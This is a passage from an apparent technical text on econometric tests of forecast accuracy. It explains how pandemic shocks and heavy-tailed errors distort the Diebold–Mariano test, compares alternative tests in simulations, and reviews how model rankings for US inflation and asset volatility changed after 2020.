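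Simulations by Iacone and colleagues show the same pattern. They drew 10,000 samples of 80 quarters and added a shock that favoured the better forecaster. The table gives the share of samples in which the test, with a bandwidth of 8, detected that forecaster's lead.

| Lead in ordinary quarters | Length of shock | No shock | Shock of 13 | Shock of 26 | Shock of 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 1 quarter | 98% | 98% | 87% | 12% |
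| 0.65 | 3 quarters | 98% | 67% | 1% | 0% |
| 1.3 | 1 quarter | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |
| 1.3 | 3 quarters | 100% | 100% | 90% | 0% |

If a model's lead in ordinary quarters is large enough, it can remain significant after a one-quarter shock, but not after a shock of the same size that lasts three quarters. Here $\sigma\sqrt{T}$ is about 12, so the lead remains significant after a one-quarter shock of 13. Quarterly macroeconomic data are especially vulnerable because the samples are short. With 10,000 daily observations, as in finance, a shock would have to be about 100 times the ordinary noise to have the same effect.

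### Professional forecasters against a forecast of no growth

The theorem predicts that adding 2020 to a comparison can increase a forecaster's lead yet make it statistically insignificant. Iacone and colleagues tested this on US nominal GDP from 2000Q1 onward, comparing the median nowcast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters with a forecast that GDP would stay at its last published level. The table also shows the average lead and standard error that their published figures imply. Positive values favour the professionals (the paper subtracts in the opposite order, so its signs are reversed).

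| | To 2019Q4 | To 2020Q3 |
|---|---|---|
| RMSFE, professional forecasters | 0.608 | 0.769 |
| RMSFE, no growth | 1.289 | 1.941 |
| Ratio of RMSFEs | 0.472 | 0.396 |
| Average lead in squared error | 1.29 | 3.18 |
| Implied standard error | 0.22 | 1.81 |
| DM statistic | 5.76 | 1.75 |
| 5% critical value | 2.26 | 2.25 |

Squaring the RMSFE ratios gives relative MSFEs of 0.22 and 0.16. Adding three quarters made the professionals' average lead about two and a half times as large and its standard error about eight times as large. Those three quarters account for roughly 60% of the professionals' total lead over all 83 quarters. The largest differential was 96.8 in those three quarters and 6.0 in the previous 80.

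The benchmark is deliberately poor, so the insignificant result is a failure of the test, not evidence that the two forecasts are equally good. The statistic settled at 1.75 rather than 1 because the professionals were also clearly more accurate in ordinary quarters.

The bandwidth also matters. In their 2024 draft, Iacone and colleagues used a bandwidth of 2, and the statistic fell from 7.27 to 1.92, against a critical value of 2.03. The conclusion is the same, but the margin is much smaller. With shorter bandwidths, the test treats the three neighbouring quarters more like separate pieces of evidence. In the simulations with a lead of 1.3 and a three-quarter shock of 52, the test detected the lead in 28% of samples with a bandwidth of 3 and in none with a bandwidth of 8.

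Longer disturbances weaken the test in a similar way. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments* that if the mean of the loss differential changes over time, the estimated long-run variance grows without limit. The test then almost never rejects a true null hypothesis in large samples, and it can lose power against a false one. An autoregression whose coefficient jumps when 2020 enters its estimation sample produces this kind of change.

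Very persistent differentials cause a different problem. Coroneo and Iacone compared an autoregression for euro area inflation with two simple benchmarks, a constant forecast of 2% and a rolling average. The benchmarks were worse at short horizons, but the test could not establish this. Forecasts that stay wrong in the same direction for years, as many inflation forecasts did after 2021, are likely to produce persistent differentials. Beyond a certain degree of persistence, the test instead often rejects a true null hypothesis.

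### Heavy tails and false rejections

The theorem treats the shock as an addition to otherwise well-behaved data. It assumes that the ordinary noise $u_s$ has a finite variance and at least four finite moments. Another possibility is that extreme quarters belong to the normal workings of the series, which has heavy tails. A variable $X$ has a tail index $\kappa$ if, for large $x$,

$$P(|X| > x) \approx C\,x^{-\kappa} .$$

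A low index $\kappa$ means that extremes are common. The variance is infinite if $\kappa$ is below 2, and the mean doesn't exist if $\kappa$ is below 1. Any sample has a finite variance, but if the true variance is infinite, the sample variance never converges to a fixed value as data accumulate.

Squared loss makes this much more likely. If a forecast error $e$ has a tail index of $\kappa$, then

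$$P(e^2 > x) = P\left(|e| > \sqrt{x}\right) \approx C\,x^{-\kappa/2} ,$$

so squaring halves the index. Errors with an index of 3 have a finite variance, but their squares have an index of 1.5 and an infinite one.

The tail index of the loss differential depends on the forecasts. If both forecasts stay close to zero while output collapses, the differential is roughly proportional to the outcome and has the outcome's original index. If only one forecast follows the collapse, as when the professional forecasters are compared with the no-growth benchmark, the differential is close to the square of the outcome and has the halved index.

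Yamashita (2021), in *Forecast Comparison Tests Under Fat-Tails*, had already questioned whether loss differentials have the finite moments that the test requires. *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* derives what happens when they do not. For a tail index between 1 and 2, the statistic converges to a ratio of two non-normal variables, which are dependent because the same few extreme observations drive both the average and its standard error. If those extremes mostly favour one forecast, the distribution of the ratio is lopsided, and critical values of ±1.96 are wrong. A larger sample doesn't fix this, because it also brings larger extremes.

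The paper simulates differentials with a true mean of zero, so every rejection is a mistake. In the skewed case, 90% of the extreme values fall on one side. The table gives the share of 10,000 samples in which a 5% test rejected.

| Tail index | Symmetric, 1,000 observations | Symmetric, 100,000 observations | Skewed, 1,000 observations | Skewed, 100,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 4.9% | 3.0% | 71.2% | 70.6% |
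| 1.3 | 6.1% | 4.1% | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| 1.5 | 6.8% | 4.5% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 1.7 | 7.4% | 4.8% | 11.1% | 8.1% |
| 1.9 | 7.6% | 5.5% | 8.0% | 6.0% |

Infinite variance alone has little effect on the test's error rate, which stays near 5% when the tails are symmetric. The error rate is seriously distorted only when the tails are both heavy and skewed. The headline error rate of about 70% comes from the most extreme case, with a tail index of 1.1.

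The paper's own data are less extreme. The paper estimates a tail index of about 1.5 for the loss differential between two methods of forecasting the risk of losses on the Korean won against the dollar, with about 86% of the extremes on one side. The simulations suggest a false rejection rate of 16% to 18% for such data. With the standard test, one model was significantly better than all nine rivals, but its lead over the three simplest methods was not significant with critical values that allow for heavy tails.

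In the invented example, if each quarter has a 1 in 161 chance of being a shock, the two models are equally accurate in the long run and the null hypothesis is true. But about 61% of 80-quarter windows contain no shock. If the ordinary differentials have a standard deviation of 1, the statistic in such a window is about −4.5, and the simple model appears significantly better. In a window with one shock, the statistic is about 0.5, which is not significant. A nominal 5% test therefore rejects the true null about 61% of the time, always in favour of the simple model.

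This distribution has a finite variance, so the error would shrink in a sample of many centuries, but an 80-quarter window is too short for that.

### Whether 2020 was a one-off

Both failures arise because a few observations dominate the average and its standard error. If the test period includes a shock, the shock inflates the standard error and the test loses power. If shocks are part of the process but too few have occurred in the test period, the standard error is too small, and the test can give a significant result that a run of calm quarters doesn't justify.

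For quarterly GDP, the one-off description fits a window that includes 2020 better, because there were only a few extreme quarters and they soon passed. The survey comparison also behaved as the theorem predicts. An insignificant result from such a window is very weak evidence about whether the models differ.

Windows that end in 2019 or leave out 2020 carry the opposite risk if one model does well mainly in crises. The euro area factor model owed its whole lead to recessions, so in a window without a recession, the test could easily favour the historical mean. That result would hold for expansions but not for the two models' average accuracy overall.

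The null hypothesis itself depends on whether shocks like the pandemic recur, because the average loss has to include them only if they do. Diebold notes that his conditions may still hold when a series has breaks, provided the breaks have "a stationary rhythm", as when an economy keeps switching between two states. A single pandemic is not enough to show whether such shocks follow a pattern of this kind.

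More quarters of calm data add little evidence, because the strength of the evidence depends mainly on the number of extreme events. Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, proves a version of this for forecasts of rare outcomes, such as very wide prediction intervals. When the expected number of outcomes beyond the forecast limits is small, every valid test has almost no power, and the Diebold–Mariano test often favours the less cautious forecaster, regardless of which is better. He compared risk forecasts for seven stock indices in windows of 250 days. Of the significant results that favoured the less cautious model, 18.4% contradicted the ranking on the remaining days, compared with 6.9% of those that favoured the more cautious one. GDP comparisons differ from these in many ways, but an 80-quarter window with one pandemic contains even fewer extreme events.

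Estimating the tail index doesn't settle whether the variance is finite either. The usual estimate from the $k$ largest observations has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{k}$ times the estimate. With four extreme quarters, an estimate of 2 has a standard error of 1, so the data are compatible with both an undefined mean and a finite variance. Even this standard error is too small, because the extreme quarters of 2020 were not independent.

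Waiting for more data would not soon settle whether shocks like the one in 2020 recur. If they occur on average once in 161 quarters, an 80-quarter window has about a 30% chance of containing exactly one, so the window we have would be unremarkable. It would be equally unremarkable if 2020 was unique. To reject that rate of recurrence at the 5% level, forecasters would have to see about 481 further quarters, or 120 years, without a shock.

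## Tests for brief instability and heavy-tailed errors

Econometricians have developed several tests for comparisons in which a few extreme quarters make the Diebold–Mariano test unreliable. Some look for periods in which the two models' relative accuracy changed. Others compare average accuracy but replace the standard normal critical values. Almost all require either knowing in advance when the shock happened or having more data than a quarterly comparison usually has.

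### The fluctuation test for lasting shifts

If one model is more accurate for 40 quarters and then less accurate by the same amount for the next 40, the average loss differential is zero, and the Diebold–Mariano test finds no difference between the models. Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi introduced the fluctuation test in 2010 for such cases. It checks whether either model was more accurate over some part of the evaluation window.

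The researcher picks a stretch of $k$ quarters, moves it through the window one quarter at a time and computes

$$F_s = \frac{1}{\hat{\sigma}\sqrt{k}}\sum_{t=s-k/2}^{s+k/2-1} d_t ,$$

where $\hat{\sigma}$ is the same long-run standard deviation as in the Diebold–Mariano test, estimated from the whole window. She then takes the largest absolute value of $F_s$. Because this is the most extreme of many statistics, its critical value is higher than 1.96. When $k$ is 30% of the window, it is 3.01 at the 5% level. With 80 quarters, each stretch then covers 24 quarters, or six years.

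The test suits slow changes, such as a model that loses its accuracy advantage when inflation settles at a new level. Giacomini and Rossi also proposed a test for a single permanent reversal.

The fluctuation test, like the Diebold–Mariano test, fails to detect a brief shock because the shock also inflates $\hat{\sigma}$. If one quarter has a differential of $D$ and all others are near zero, $\hat{\sigma}$ is about $D/\sqrt{T}$. The largest $F_s$ is then about $\sqrt{T/k}$, or 1.8 when $k$ is 30% of the window, so a shock in a single quarter cannot raise it to the critical value of 3.01, however large the shock is. In the invented 80-quarter example, $F_s$ reaches only 1.55 in the stretches that contain the shock.

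Shortening the stretch does not solve the problem. In simulations from *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy* (Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga, 2026), the fluctuation test with stretches of 3 to 14 observations rejected a true null hypothesis 7% to 17% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

### The S test for a known episode

A researcher who knows the date of a shock in advance can test directly whether that episode differs from the rest of the window. Iacone and colleagues' S test does this by adapting Donald Andrews's 2003 test for instability at the end of a sample. It ranks the episode against the ordinary quarters, because a normal approximation would make no sense for an average of one or two quarters.

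For a shock in a single quarter $\tau$, the steps are:

1. Average all $T$ loss differentials and compute $S = (d_\tau - \bar{d})^2$, the squared distance of the shock quarter from that average.
2. For each ordinary quarter, compute its squared distance from the average of the other ordinary quarters.
3. Reject the hypothesis of no change if $S$ exceeds the 95th percentile of the distances from step 2.

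With 79 ordinary quarters, the shock quarter must be among the four most unusual of all 80 for the test to reject at the 5% level. Suppose the ordinary differentials have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2, as in an earlier example. The 95th percentile of $S$ is then about 15. A shock quarter with a differential of 10 gives an $S$ of 88, and one with a differential of 80 gives more than 6,000. As the shock grows, $S$ rises further above the 95th percentile, whereas the Diebold–Mariano statistic falls towards 1.

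For an episode of $k$ quarters, the simplest version adds up the episode's deviations from the average, squares the sum and divides by $k$. The researcher compares the result with the same calculation for every run of $k$ consecutive ordinary quarters. If the more accurate model changes during the episode, positive and negative values can cancel in the sum. In the invented comparison for 2015 to 2024, the differentials in the first three quarters of 2020 were −2, +30 and −20. They add up to only 8, so the statistic makes the episode look much milder than it was.

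The S test also assumes that the differentials have the same distribution, including the same variance, throughout the ordinary period. The Diebold–Mariano test allows more variation. If the ordinary period includes the financial crisis, the 95th percentile may depend almost entirely on the differentials from 2008 and 2009, and the threshold will be high.

### The MAX procedure for an unknown date

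A researcher who doesn't know which quarter to test can use the MAX procedure. Iacone and colleagues took it from a method that Harvey, Leybourne, Sollis and Taylor published in 2021 for finding periods in which US share returns are predictable. The researcher divides the window into a training period, which she assumes is stable, and a later monitoring period. She concludes that relative accuracy changed if the largest squared differential in the monitoring period exceeds the largest in the training period.

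If nothing changed, every quarter is equally likely to contain the maximum. The false-positive rate is therefore simply the monitoring period's share of the quarters:

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{\text{monitoring quarters}}{\text{training quarters} + \text{monitoring quarters}} .$$

A test at the 5% level requires 19 training quarters for each monitoring quarter. Monitoring 2020Q1 to 2020Q3 with training data from 2000 to 2019 gives a level of 3/83, or 3.6%. Monitoring the ten quarters that the Bank of England removes from its GDP statistics would require 190 training quarters at the 5% level, going back to 1972.

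The procedure can detect fairly small shocks, because the largest of $T$ normal draws grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln T}$, far more slowly than the $\sqrt{T}$ that governs the Diebold–Mariano test. But the result depends entirely on a single calendar quarter in the training period, so one extreme quarter can hide a later shock. A researcher who deletes whichever quarter the procedure flags and then runs a Diebold–Mariano test on the rest is also selecting the sample based on its results.

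### How the four tests compare in simulations

Iacone and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations with windows of 80 quarters. In each one, two forecasters predict a variable that depends on a slowly moving factor, which each observes with random noise of the same variance. Both estimate their models on rolling windows of 20 quarters. Iacone and colleagues then changed the second forecaster's noise variance in all, some or one of the quarters. They used stretches of 30% for the fluctuation test and monitored the last four quarters with the MAX procedure. The table shows how often each test rejected at the 5% level.

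| Second forecaster's noise variance | Diebold–Mariano | Fluctuation | S | MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.3% | 4.7% | 4.6% | 5.1% |
| Doubled in all 80 quarters | 92.5% | 65.8% | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| Four times as high in the last 20 quarters | 54.7% | 88.4% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Four times as high in the last quarter | 4.7% | 3.4% | 42.6% | 33.5% |
| Eight times as high in the last quarter | 3.4% | 2.1% | 67.2% | 60.9% |
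| One tenth as high in the last quarter | 5.3% | 4.8% | 2.4% | 4.4% |

The Diebold–Mariano test works best when the difference in forecast accuracy is permanent, the fluctuation test when it lasts 20 quarters, and the S test and MAX procedure when it lasts a single quarter. The S test detects a brief shock slightly more often than the MAX procedure because it uses the shock's exact date. The MAX procedure does poorly when the change lasts 20 quarters, partly because 16 of them fall in its training period.

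In the last row, the second forecaster became much more accurate for one quarter, but neither the S test nor the MAX procedure detected the change. Both can miss a brief improvement because they detect unusually large differentials, and less noise makes the differentials smaller.

### A change in accuracy is not a ranking

The S test and the MAX procedure square the differentials, so they cannot show which model gained. A rejection means only that the differentials in the episode don't fit with those in the other quarters. In the invented 80-quarter example, both would flag the shock quarter, even though the complex model was more accurate in that quarter and less accurate in the other 79. Both can also reject when one model is more accurate throughout, if its lead widens during the episode.

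A rejection doesn't prove that one model became relatively better. If two equally good forecasters both make much larger errors in 2020, their losses will differ by much more than usual, in a direction that depends on luck, and both procedures may reject. Iacone and colleagues point out that the noise in their simulation also changes the variance of the loss differentials, which particularly affects these two procedures.

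After a rejection, a researcher should therefore report the episode's average differential, with its sign, as a description of what happened, and separately test which model was better in the ordinary quarters.

### Why the weights must come from before the shock

Loss differentials in neighbouring quarters are often correlated, so Andrews proposed a version of the S statistic that allows for this. If $U$ is the vector of the episode's distances from the average, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of such distances over $k$ consecutive quarters and $\iota$ is a vector of ones, then

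$$S = \frac{(\iota'\Sigma^{-1}U)^2}{\iota'\Sigma^{-1}\iota} .$$

The inverse matrix gives less weight to quarters in which large movements are normal. Andrews suggested estimating $\Sigma$ from the whole sample, which makes the false-positive rate slightly more accurate in small samples. But if the sample includes a huge shock, the shock counts as normal variation, so the test gives the least weight to the quarters it is supposed to examine.

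In simulations with a three-quarter episode, Iacone and colleagues found that the test with whole-sample weights detected 78% of moderately large shocks but only 72% of somewhat larger ones. Its detection rate never exceeded 85%. With weights estimated from the quarters before the shock, the rate rose steadily to 100% as shocks grew larger. Using no weights worked as well, probably because the simulated differentials were only weakly correlated.

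The choice reversed the result for US nominal GDP when they compared professional forecasters with a forecast of no growth. The table gives the results for the first three quarters of 2020 from the 2024 draft of their paper.

| Weights in the S test | Statistic | 5% critical value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7,576 | 10.9 |
| Estimated from the whole sample | 0.21 | 1.92 |
| Estimated from 2000 to 2019 | 3,060 | 3.6 |

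The test with whole-sample weights did not detect anything unusual about the pandemic, but the MAX procedure did. The fluctuation test lost its power in the same way as the Diebold–Mariano test. Its largest value in the professionals' favour fell from 5.83 in the sample up to 2019, well above the critical value of 3.01, to 2.49 with 2020 included.

### Subsampling when the tails are heavy

The S test treats the shock as an exception. If extreme values are instead part of how a series normally behaves, a researcher can keep every observation and replace the critical values of ±1.96 with ones taken from the data. *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* does this by subsampling, which means computing the same statistic on many short blocks of the sample. The statistic is

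$$T_n = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n} d_t}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{n} d_t^2}} .$$

The researcher computes $T_n$ from all $n$ observations, then computes the same statistic from every block of $b$ consecutive observations, where $b$ is about $1.5\sqrt{n}$. She rejects equal accuracy if $T_n$ lies outside the range between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the block statistics.

The method works because extreme observations affect the numerator and denominator of the ratio by similar amounts, whatever the tail index. The blocks also reproduce the skewed distribution that makes critical values from the normal distribution wrong. The researcher doesn't have to estimate the tail index or the long-run variance, and the test remains valid if the variance is finite.

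The subsampling test needs a lot of data, though. In the paper's simulations with lopsided tails and a tail index of 1.5, it rejected a true null hypothesis 8.3% of the time with 1,000 observations, compared with 18.0% for the Diebold–Mariano test. With an index of 1.1, it rejected a true null 50.4% of the time with 1,000 observations and still 15.1% with 100,000. If the index is below 1, the mean doesn't exist and the test has no power. For that case, the paper proposes multiplying $T_n$ by the average absolute differential.

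The paper uses these critical values to compare ten methods of forecasting won–dollar risk. Each method forecasts the daily loss that investors should exceed on only 5% of days. The methods range from simple rolling windows of past returns to volatility models, and the test period covers 6,333 trading days from 2000 to 2025. A GARCH model, in which each day's volatility depends on recent returns and volatility, performed best. The table shows its lead over the three rolling-window methods, and positive values favour the GARCH model.

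| Rival method | Diebold–Mariano statistic | Subsampling statistic | Range for no rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125-day window | 2.96 | 3.42 | −1.98 to 3.61 |
| 250-day window | 3.20 | 3.98 | −2.11 to 4.89 |
| 500-day window | 3.76 | 5.23 | −2.09 to 6.29 |

Only the Diebold–Mariano statistics are significant. The ranges are lopsided because rolling-window forecasts occasionally produce extreme losses, so large values in the GARCH model's favour are more likely than the normal distribution implies. The Diebold–Mariano test rejects equal accuracy in 15 of the 24 comparisons that involve a rolling-window method, and the subsampling test rejects it in one.

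These results show that 26 years of daily data contain too few extreme days to determine whether the simple methods are as good as the GARCH model, which still had the lowest average loss.

Subsampling works much less well for quarterly comparisons. With 80 quarters, the rule gives blocks of 13, so only six fit into the window without overlapping. A steady lead also raises the block statistics, which raises the upper critical value. If a model's average lead is a quarter of the standard deviation of the differentials, the full-sample statistic is about 2.2, which is significant under the normal critical values. But the subsampling critical value is about 0.9 + 1.96, or 2.9. To have an even chance of significance, the lead would have to be about 1.7 times as large as under the Diebold–Mariano test.

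### A test based on short rolling averages

Demetrescu and colleagues proposed a test that resembles the fluctuation test but uses much shorter stretches. Their rule of thumb sets the length at $0.3\,T^{0.65}$, rounded down, which gives 5 quarters in a window of 80 and 9 in a window of 200. The researcher multiplies the average differential over each stretch by $\sqrt{\tau}/\hat{\omega}$, where $\tau$ is now the length of the stretch and $\hat{\omega}$ is the long-run standard deviation, and takes the largest absolute value. The critical value comes from the Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many random draws, and is about 3.9 for 80 quarters.

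The main advantage of testing over a stretch of only a few quarters is that estimation error has a small effect compared with ordinary noise. A model's estimated parameters are never exactly right, and the same error can affect its forecasts throughout the evaluation window. The Diebold–Mariano test does not account for this, which can lead to false rejections when the evaluation window is long relative to the estimation sample. Researchers can correct for it only if they know how each model was estimated, and professional forecasters rarely publish that.

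In simulations with 100 observations for estimation and 100 for evaluation, the Diebold–Mariano test and the new test both rejected a true null hypothesis about 5% of the time for models estimated by ordinary least squares. For two shrinkage methods common in machine learning, the Diebold–Mariano test rejected it 15.0% of the time and the new test 5.9%. For models estimated with instrumental variables, a method that replaces predictors correlated with the errors, the rejection rates were 35.2% and 9.2%.

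The new test has little power in short samples. When one model was better only in the last tenth of the evaluation window, the new test and the Diebold–Mariano test each detected this about 6% of the time with 100 observations, barely more than by chance. With 400 observations, or a century of quarterly data, the new test detected it 22% of the time and the Diebold–Mariano test 11%. In the earlier example, where the differentials have a standard deviation of 2, a model would have to lead by an average of about 3.5 for five consecutive quarters for the test statistic to exceed the critical value in an 80-quarter window.

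Large shocks are still a problem for this test, because it also divides by a standard deviation estimated from the whole window. As with the fluctuation test, a single dominant quarter pushes the statistic towards $\sqrt{80/5}$, or 4.0, which is almost exactly the critical value. Demetrescu and colleagues found this effect in their data, where the jumps of 2020 widened the significance bounds for GDP and unemployment. They also offer a version that adjusts for slow changes in volatility, but in samples of 50 it rejected a true null hypothesis in up to 13% of cases.

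One study applied eight tests to forecasts of US real GDP, inflation, unemployment and housing starts, comparing the Survey of Professional Forecasters with simple time-series models over 124 to 227 quarters. The tests based on short stretches of data found many significant differences, while the Diebold–Mariano test and the fluctuation test with long stretches found few. For housing starts, the survey's advantage in accuracy came mostly from the recessions of the early 1980s and the pandemic, and the methods performed about equally well in other periods. Similarly, factor models have gained most of their advantage in recessions.

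The paper's GDP results seem to be another case of the Diebold–Mariano statistic being pulled towards 1. The survey's mean squared error was 31.4 lower than that of a no-change forecast, with an accompanying scale estimate of 28.6. If that estimate is the standard error of the difference, which would fit the paper's mostly insignificant Diebold–Mariano results, the statistic is about 1.1. For housing starts, where the jumps were much smaller relative to normal variation, the same calculation gives about 4.2.

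### Choosing a model for the next quarter

When the relative accuracy of forecasting models changes over time, the model that did better in the past may not be the one to use next. Richter and Smetanina (2020), in *Forecast Evaluation and Selection in Unstable Environments*, therefore treat which model did better and which to use next as separate questions. They illustrate the problem with two volatility models for IBM shares from 2006 to 2017. The Diebold–Mariano test favoured one model, favoured the other or found no difference, depending on when the evaluation window began.

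Their method starts by estimating how the mean and variance of the loss differential change over time. In its simplest form, the differential follows an autoregression with slowly changing coefficients:

$$d_t = \rho_0(t/T) + \rho_1(t/T)\,d_{t-1} + \sigma(t/T)\,\varepsilon_t .$$

The researcher estimates the functions $\rho_0$, $\rho_1$ and $\sigma$ by regressions that give the most weight to nearby observations. To compare past performance, she divides the estimated mean differential in each period by the estimated $\sigma$ and averages the results over the whole sample, so that noisy periods count for less. To choose a model for the next period, she estimates the probability that the next differential will be positive, and picks the model if the whole confidence interval for this probability lies above one half.

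The probability depends only on which model wins each quarter, not on the margin. In the invented example, the method would almost certainly choose the simple model, which won 79 of 80 quarters. This is the right choice for someone who wants the model most likely to be closer next quarter, but not for someone who mainly wants to avoid a very large error.

Macroeconomic data fit the method's requirements poorly. The theory assumes that the coefficients change smoothly, which rules out a collapse and rebound within two quarters. Richter and Smetanina recommend using the first 100 observations only for initial estimation. Euro area GDP data begin in 1995, so this would leave fewer than 30 quarters for the test. The method also doesn't apply to nested models, where one model is a special case of the other, so it can't be used for the common comparison between an autoregression and the same autoregression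 with extra indicators.

### Which test fits which situation

The table matches each test to the situation it suits. The limits in the last column apply to quarterly data.

| Situation | Suitable test | Limits with quarterly data |
|---|---|---|
| A steady difference in ordinary quarters | Diebold–Mariano, without the extreme quarters | 80 quarters can be enough, with critical values for short samples |
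| A shift lasting several years, as with inflation after 2021 | Fluctuation | Stretches of about 24 quarters in a window of 80; extreme quarters hide the shift |
| A brief shock with a known date | S, with weights from before the shock | At least 19 ordinary quarters for a one-quarter shock, or 57 for a three-quarter shock if the comparison stretches are not to overlap |
| A brief shock at an unknown date | MAX | 19 stable training quarters for each quarter monitored |
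| Frequent extremes that mostly favour one model | Subsampling | Better suited to 1,000 or more daily observations |
| Short leads at unknown dates, or forecasters who don't publish their methods | Short rolling averages | Little power below about 200 quarters |
| Gradual change, and a model to choose for the next period | Richter and Smetanina's two-step method | More than 100 quarters, and no nested models |

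For a typical GDP comparison with about 80 quarters, this leaves the S test for 2020 and the Diebold–Mariano test for the ordinary quarters. The researcher should choose both the tests and the dates of the shock before seeing the results, because at least one of the seven methods is likely to support the model she prefers.

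## How published rankings changed across the pandemic

Some authors report forecast accuracy separately for the years before the pandemic, for 2020 and 2021, and for the years since. These tables show whether a ranking changed, but seldom why. The cause may be a few very bad forecasts, the data in the estimation sample or the choice of loss function.

### A lead that ended in 2019

Cubadda, Margaritella and Prifti (2026), in *Broken Adaptive Ridge in High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressions*, forecast US consumer price inflation from its own last four monthly values and the latest value of 120 other series. With so many predictors, least squares would fit chance patterns, so the five methods they compare all set weak coefficients to zero. The lasso, the best-known of these, also shrinks the strong coefficients. The other four largely avoid that. The new method, broken adaptive ridge (BAR),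 estimates the model repeatedly, and each round penalises the coefficients that were small in the round before:

$$\hat\beta^{(\tau)} = \arg\min_{\beta}\left\{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(y_t - x_t'\beta)^2 + \lambda\sum_j \frac{\beta_j^2}{\big(\hat\beta_j^{(\tau-1)}\big)^2}\right\}.$$

Once a coefficient stops changing, its penalty is $\lambda$, whatever its size. The method therefore applies roughly the same penalty to each predictor it keeps.

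The table gives one-month-ahead forecast errors relative to those of a first-order autoregression. The models use rolling windows of 360 months for forecasts up to 2000 and 492 months for later forecasts.

| Error relative to the autoregression | RMSFE, 1990–2019 | RMSFE, 2020–2021 | Mean absolute error, 2020–2021 | RMSFE, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAR | 0.86 | 1.10 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Lasso | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
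| Adaptive lasso, ridge weights | 0.93 | 1.07 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Adaptive lasso, lasso weights | 0.91 | 1.29 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| SCAD | 0.92 | 1.22 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

BAR was clearly the best method before 2020, did worse than the autoregression in 2020–2021, and has been about level with its rivals since. The plain lasso went from last place to first in the pandemic years. A likely reason is that the lasso's shrinkage dampens the effect of extreme predictor values on the forecast, while coefficients left at full size pass on the whole effect.

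The two loss measures rank the methods differently for 2020–2021. Four of the methods did worse than the autoregression on RMSFE but better on absolute error, so a few large errors among the 24 forecasts must account for their poor RMSFEs. The adaptive lasso with lasso weights ranks last on one measure and second on the other.

Before 2020, BAR also had little or no lead at three, six and twelve months, where all five methods were within 0.01 of each other. In 2020–2021, BAR was much worse than the others six months ahead (1.21 against 0.97) and slightly better twelve months ahead (0.98 against 1.03). The other four methods had identical ratios at each of these horizons, which suggests that they had kept the same few predictors, or none.

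Cubadda and colleagues also computed a model confidence set, which discards models until tests no longer reject equal accuracy among those left. For one-month forecasts over 1990–2019, only BAR remained. But they used the 50% level, which discards models on fairly weak evidence.

It is too early to say that BAR has permanently lost its advantage. The last column is based on 48 forecasts, and the months of 2020 will stay in a 492-month window until 2061. Down-weighting those months in all five methods would help distinguish a change in the economy from distortion of the estimates by the 2020 data.

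### A fall in rank that partly reversed in 2024

The same question about estimation arises in finance, where daily data give a clearer answer. Brini (2026), in *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models*, forecast the volatility of 40 US stocks, five currency pairs and five futures contracts. Realised volatility is the square root of the sum of a day's squared five-minute returns. The standard model, the heterogeneous autoregression (HAR), predicts tomorrow's volatility from today's and from the mean of the past week and of the past month:

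$$\hat\sigma_{t+1} = a + b_1\sigma_t + b_2\sigma_{\text{week}} + b_3\sigma_{\text{month}} .$$

The benchmark, Log-HAR, applies the same equation to the logarithm of volatility. Three versions add information from within the day. HAR-J adds a measure of price jumps, HAR-RS separates upward from downward moves, and HARQ gives less weight to days when volatility is hard to measure.

Brini's main loss is QLIKE. With $RV$ for the realised variance (volatility squared) and $F$ for its forecast,

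$$L = \frac{RV}{F} - \ln\frac{RV}{F} - 1 .$$

The loss depends only on the ratio of outcome to forecast, so the same proportional error produces the same loss on a calm day as on a turbulent one. The results are split at 1 March 2020 by the date of the target, and the table gives average losses for forecasts one day ahead. TTM (Tiny Time Mixers) is a small neural network from IBM, pretrained on many other series.

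| | QLIKE before March 2020 | QLIKE from March 2020 | Relative to Log-HAR, before | Relative to Log-HAR, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-HAR | 0.205 | 0.192 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| HAR | 0.203 | 0.192 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| HAR-J | 0.199 | 0.231 | 0.97 | 1.20 |
| HAR-RS | 0.207 | 0.236 | 1.01 | 1.23 |
| HARQ | 0.199 | 0.248 | 0.97 | 1.29 |
| TTM | 0.203 | 0.188 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

HARQ dropped from a tie for first to sixteenth of seventeen models, while most of the others kept their positions. After the split, Log-HAR's QLIKE was slightly lower but its MSFE for volatility doubled, so whether the later period was harder to forecast depends on the loss function.

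The results in the pre-March 2020 column cover only about 13 months for 40 of the 50 assets, because the stock data start in January 2015 and the models need about 1,000 days for estimation. The augmented models' lead in this period also holds only under QLIKE, since all three were less accurate than Log-HAR under squared error.

Brini suggests that the augmented models' extra predictors contain more measurement error in turbulent periods. Two of his other results point to the way he estimated the models. They are regressions on variance, and a day with ten times the usual volatility has a hundred times the usual variance. A plain HAR estimated on variance had an average loss over the whole sample 18.7% above Log-HAR's, about the same as HAR-J's 18.1%, so the jump term explains little of HAR-J's higher loss.

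The other result comes from a second split, at 1 January 2024. HARQ's loss relative to Log-HAR fell from 1.37 before that date to 1.04 after it, and HAR-J's fell from 1.27 to 1.00. The estimation window covers 1,000 trading days, so the days of March 2020 left it in February and March 2024. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that this is the rolling-window effect described earlier, in which a model seems to improve when the extreme data drop out. One month ahead, HAR-J did worse after January 2024 (1.13, against 1.04 before), which the window cannot explain.

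Over the full sample, HAR-J had a much higher average loss than Log-HAR, but it was significantly worse by the Diebold–Mariano test on only 11 of the 50 assets.

### Two crises with different winners

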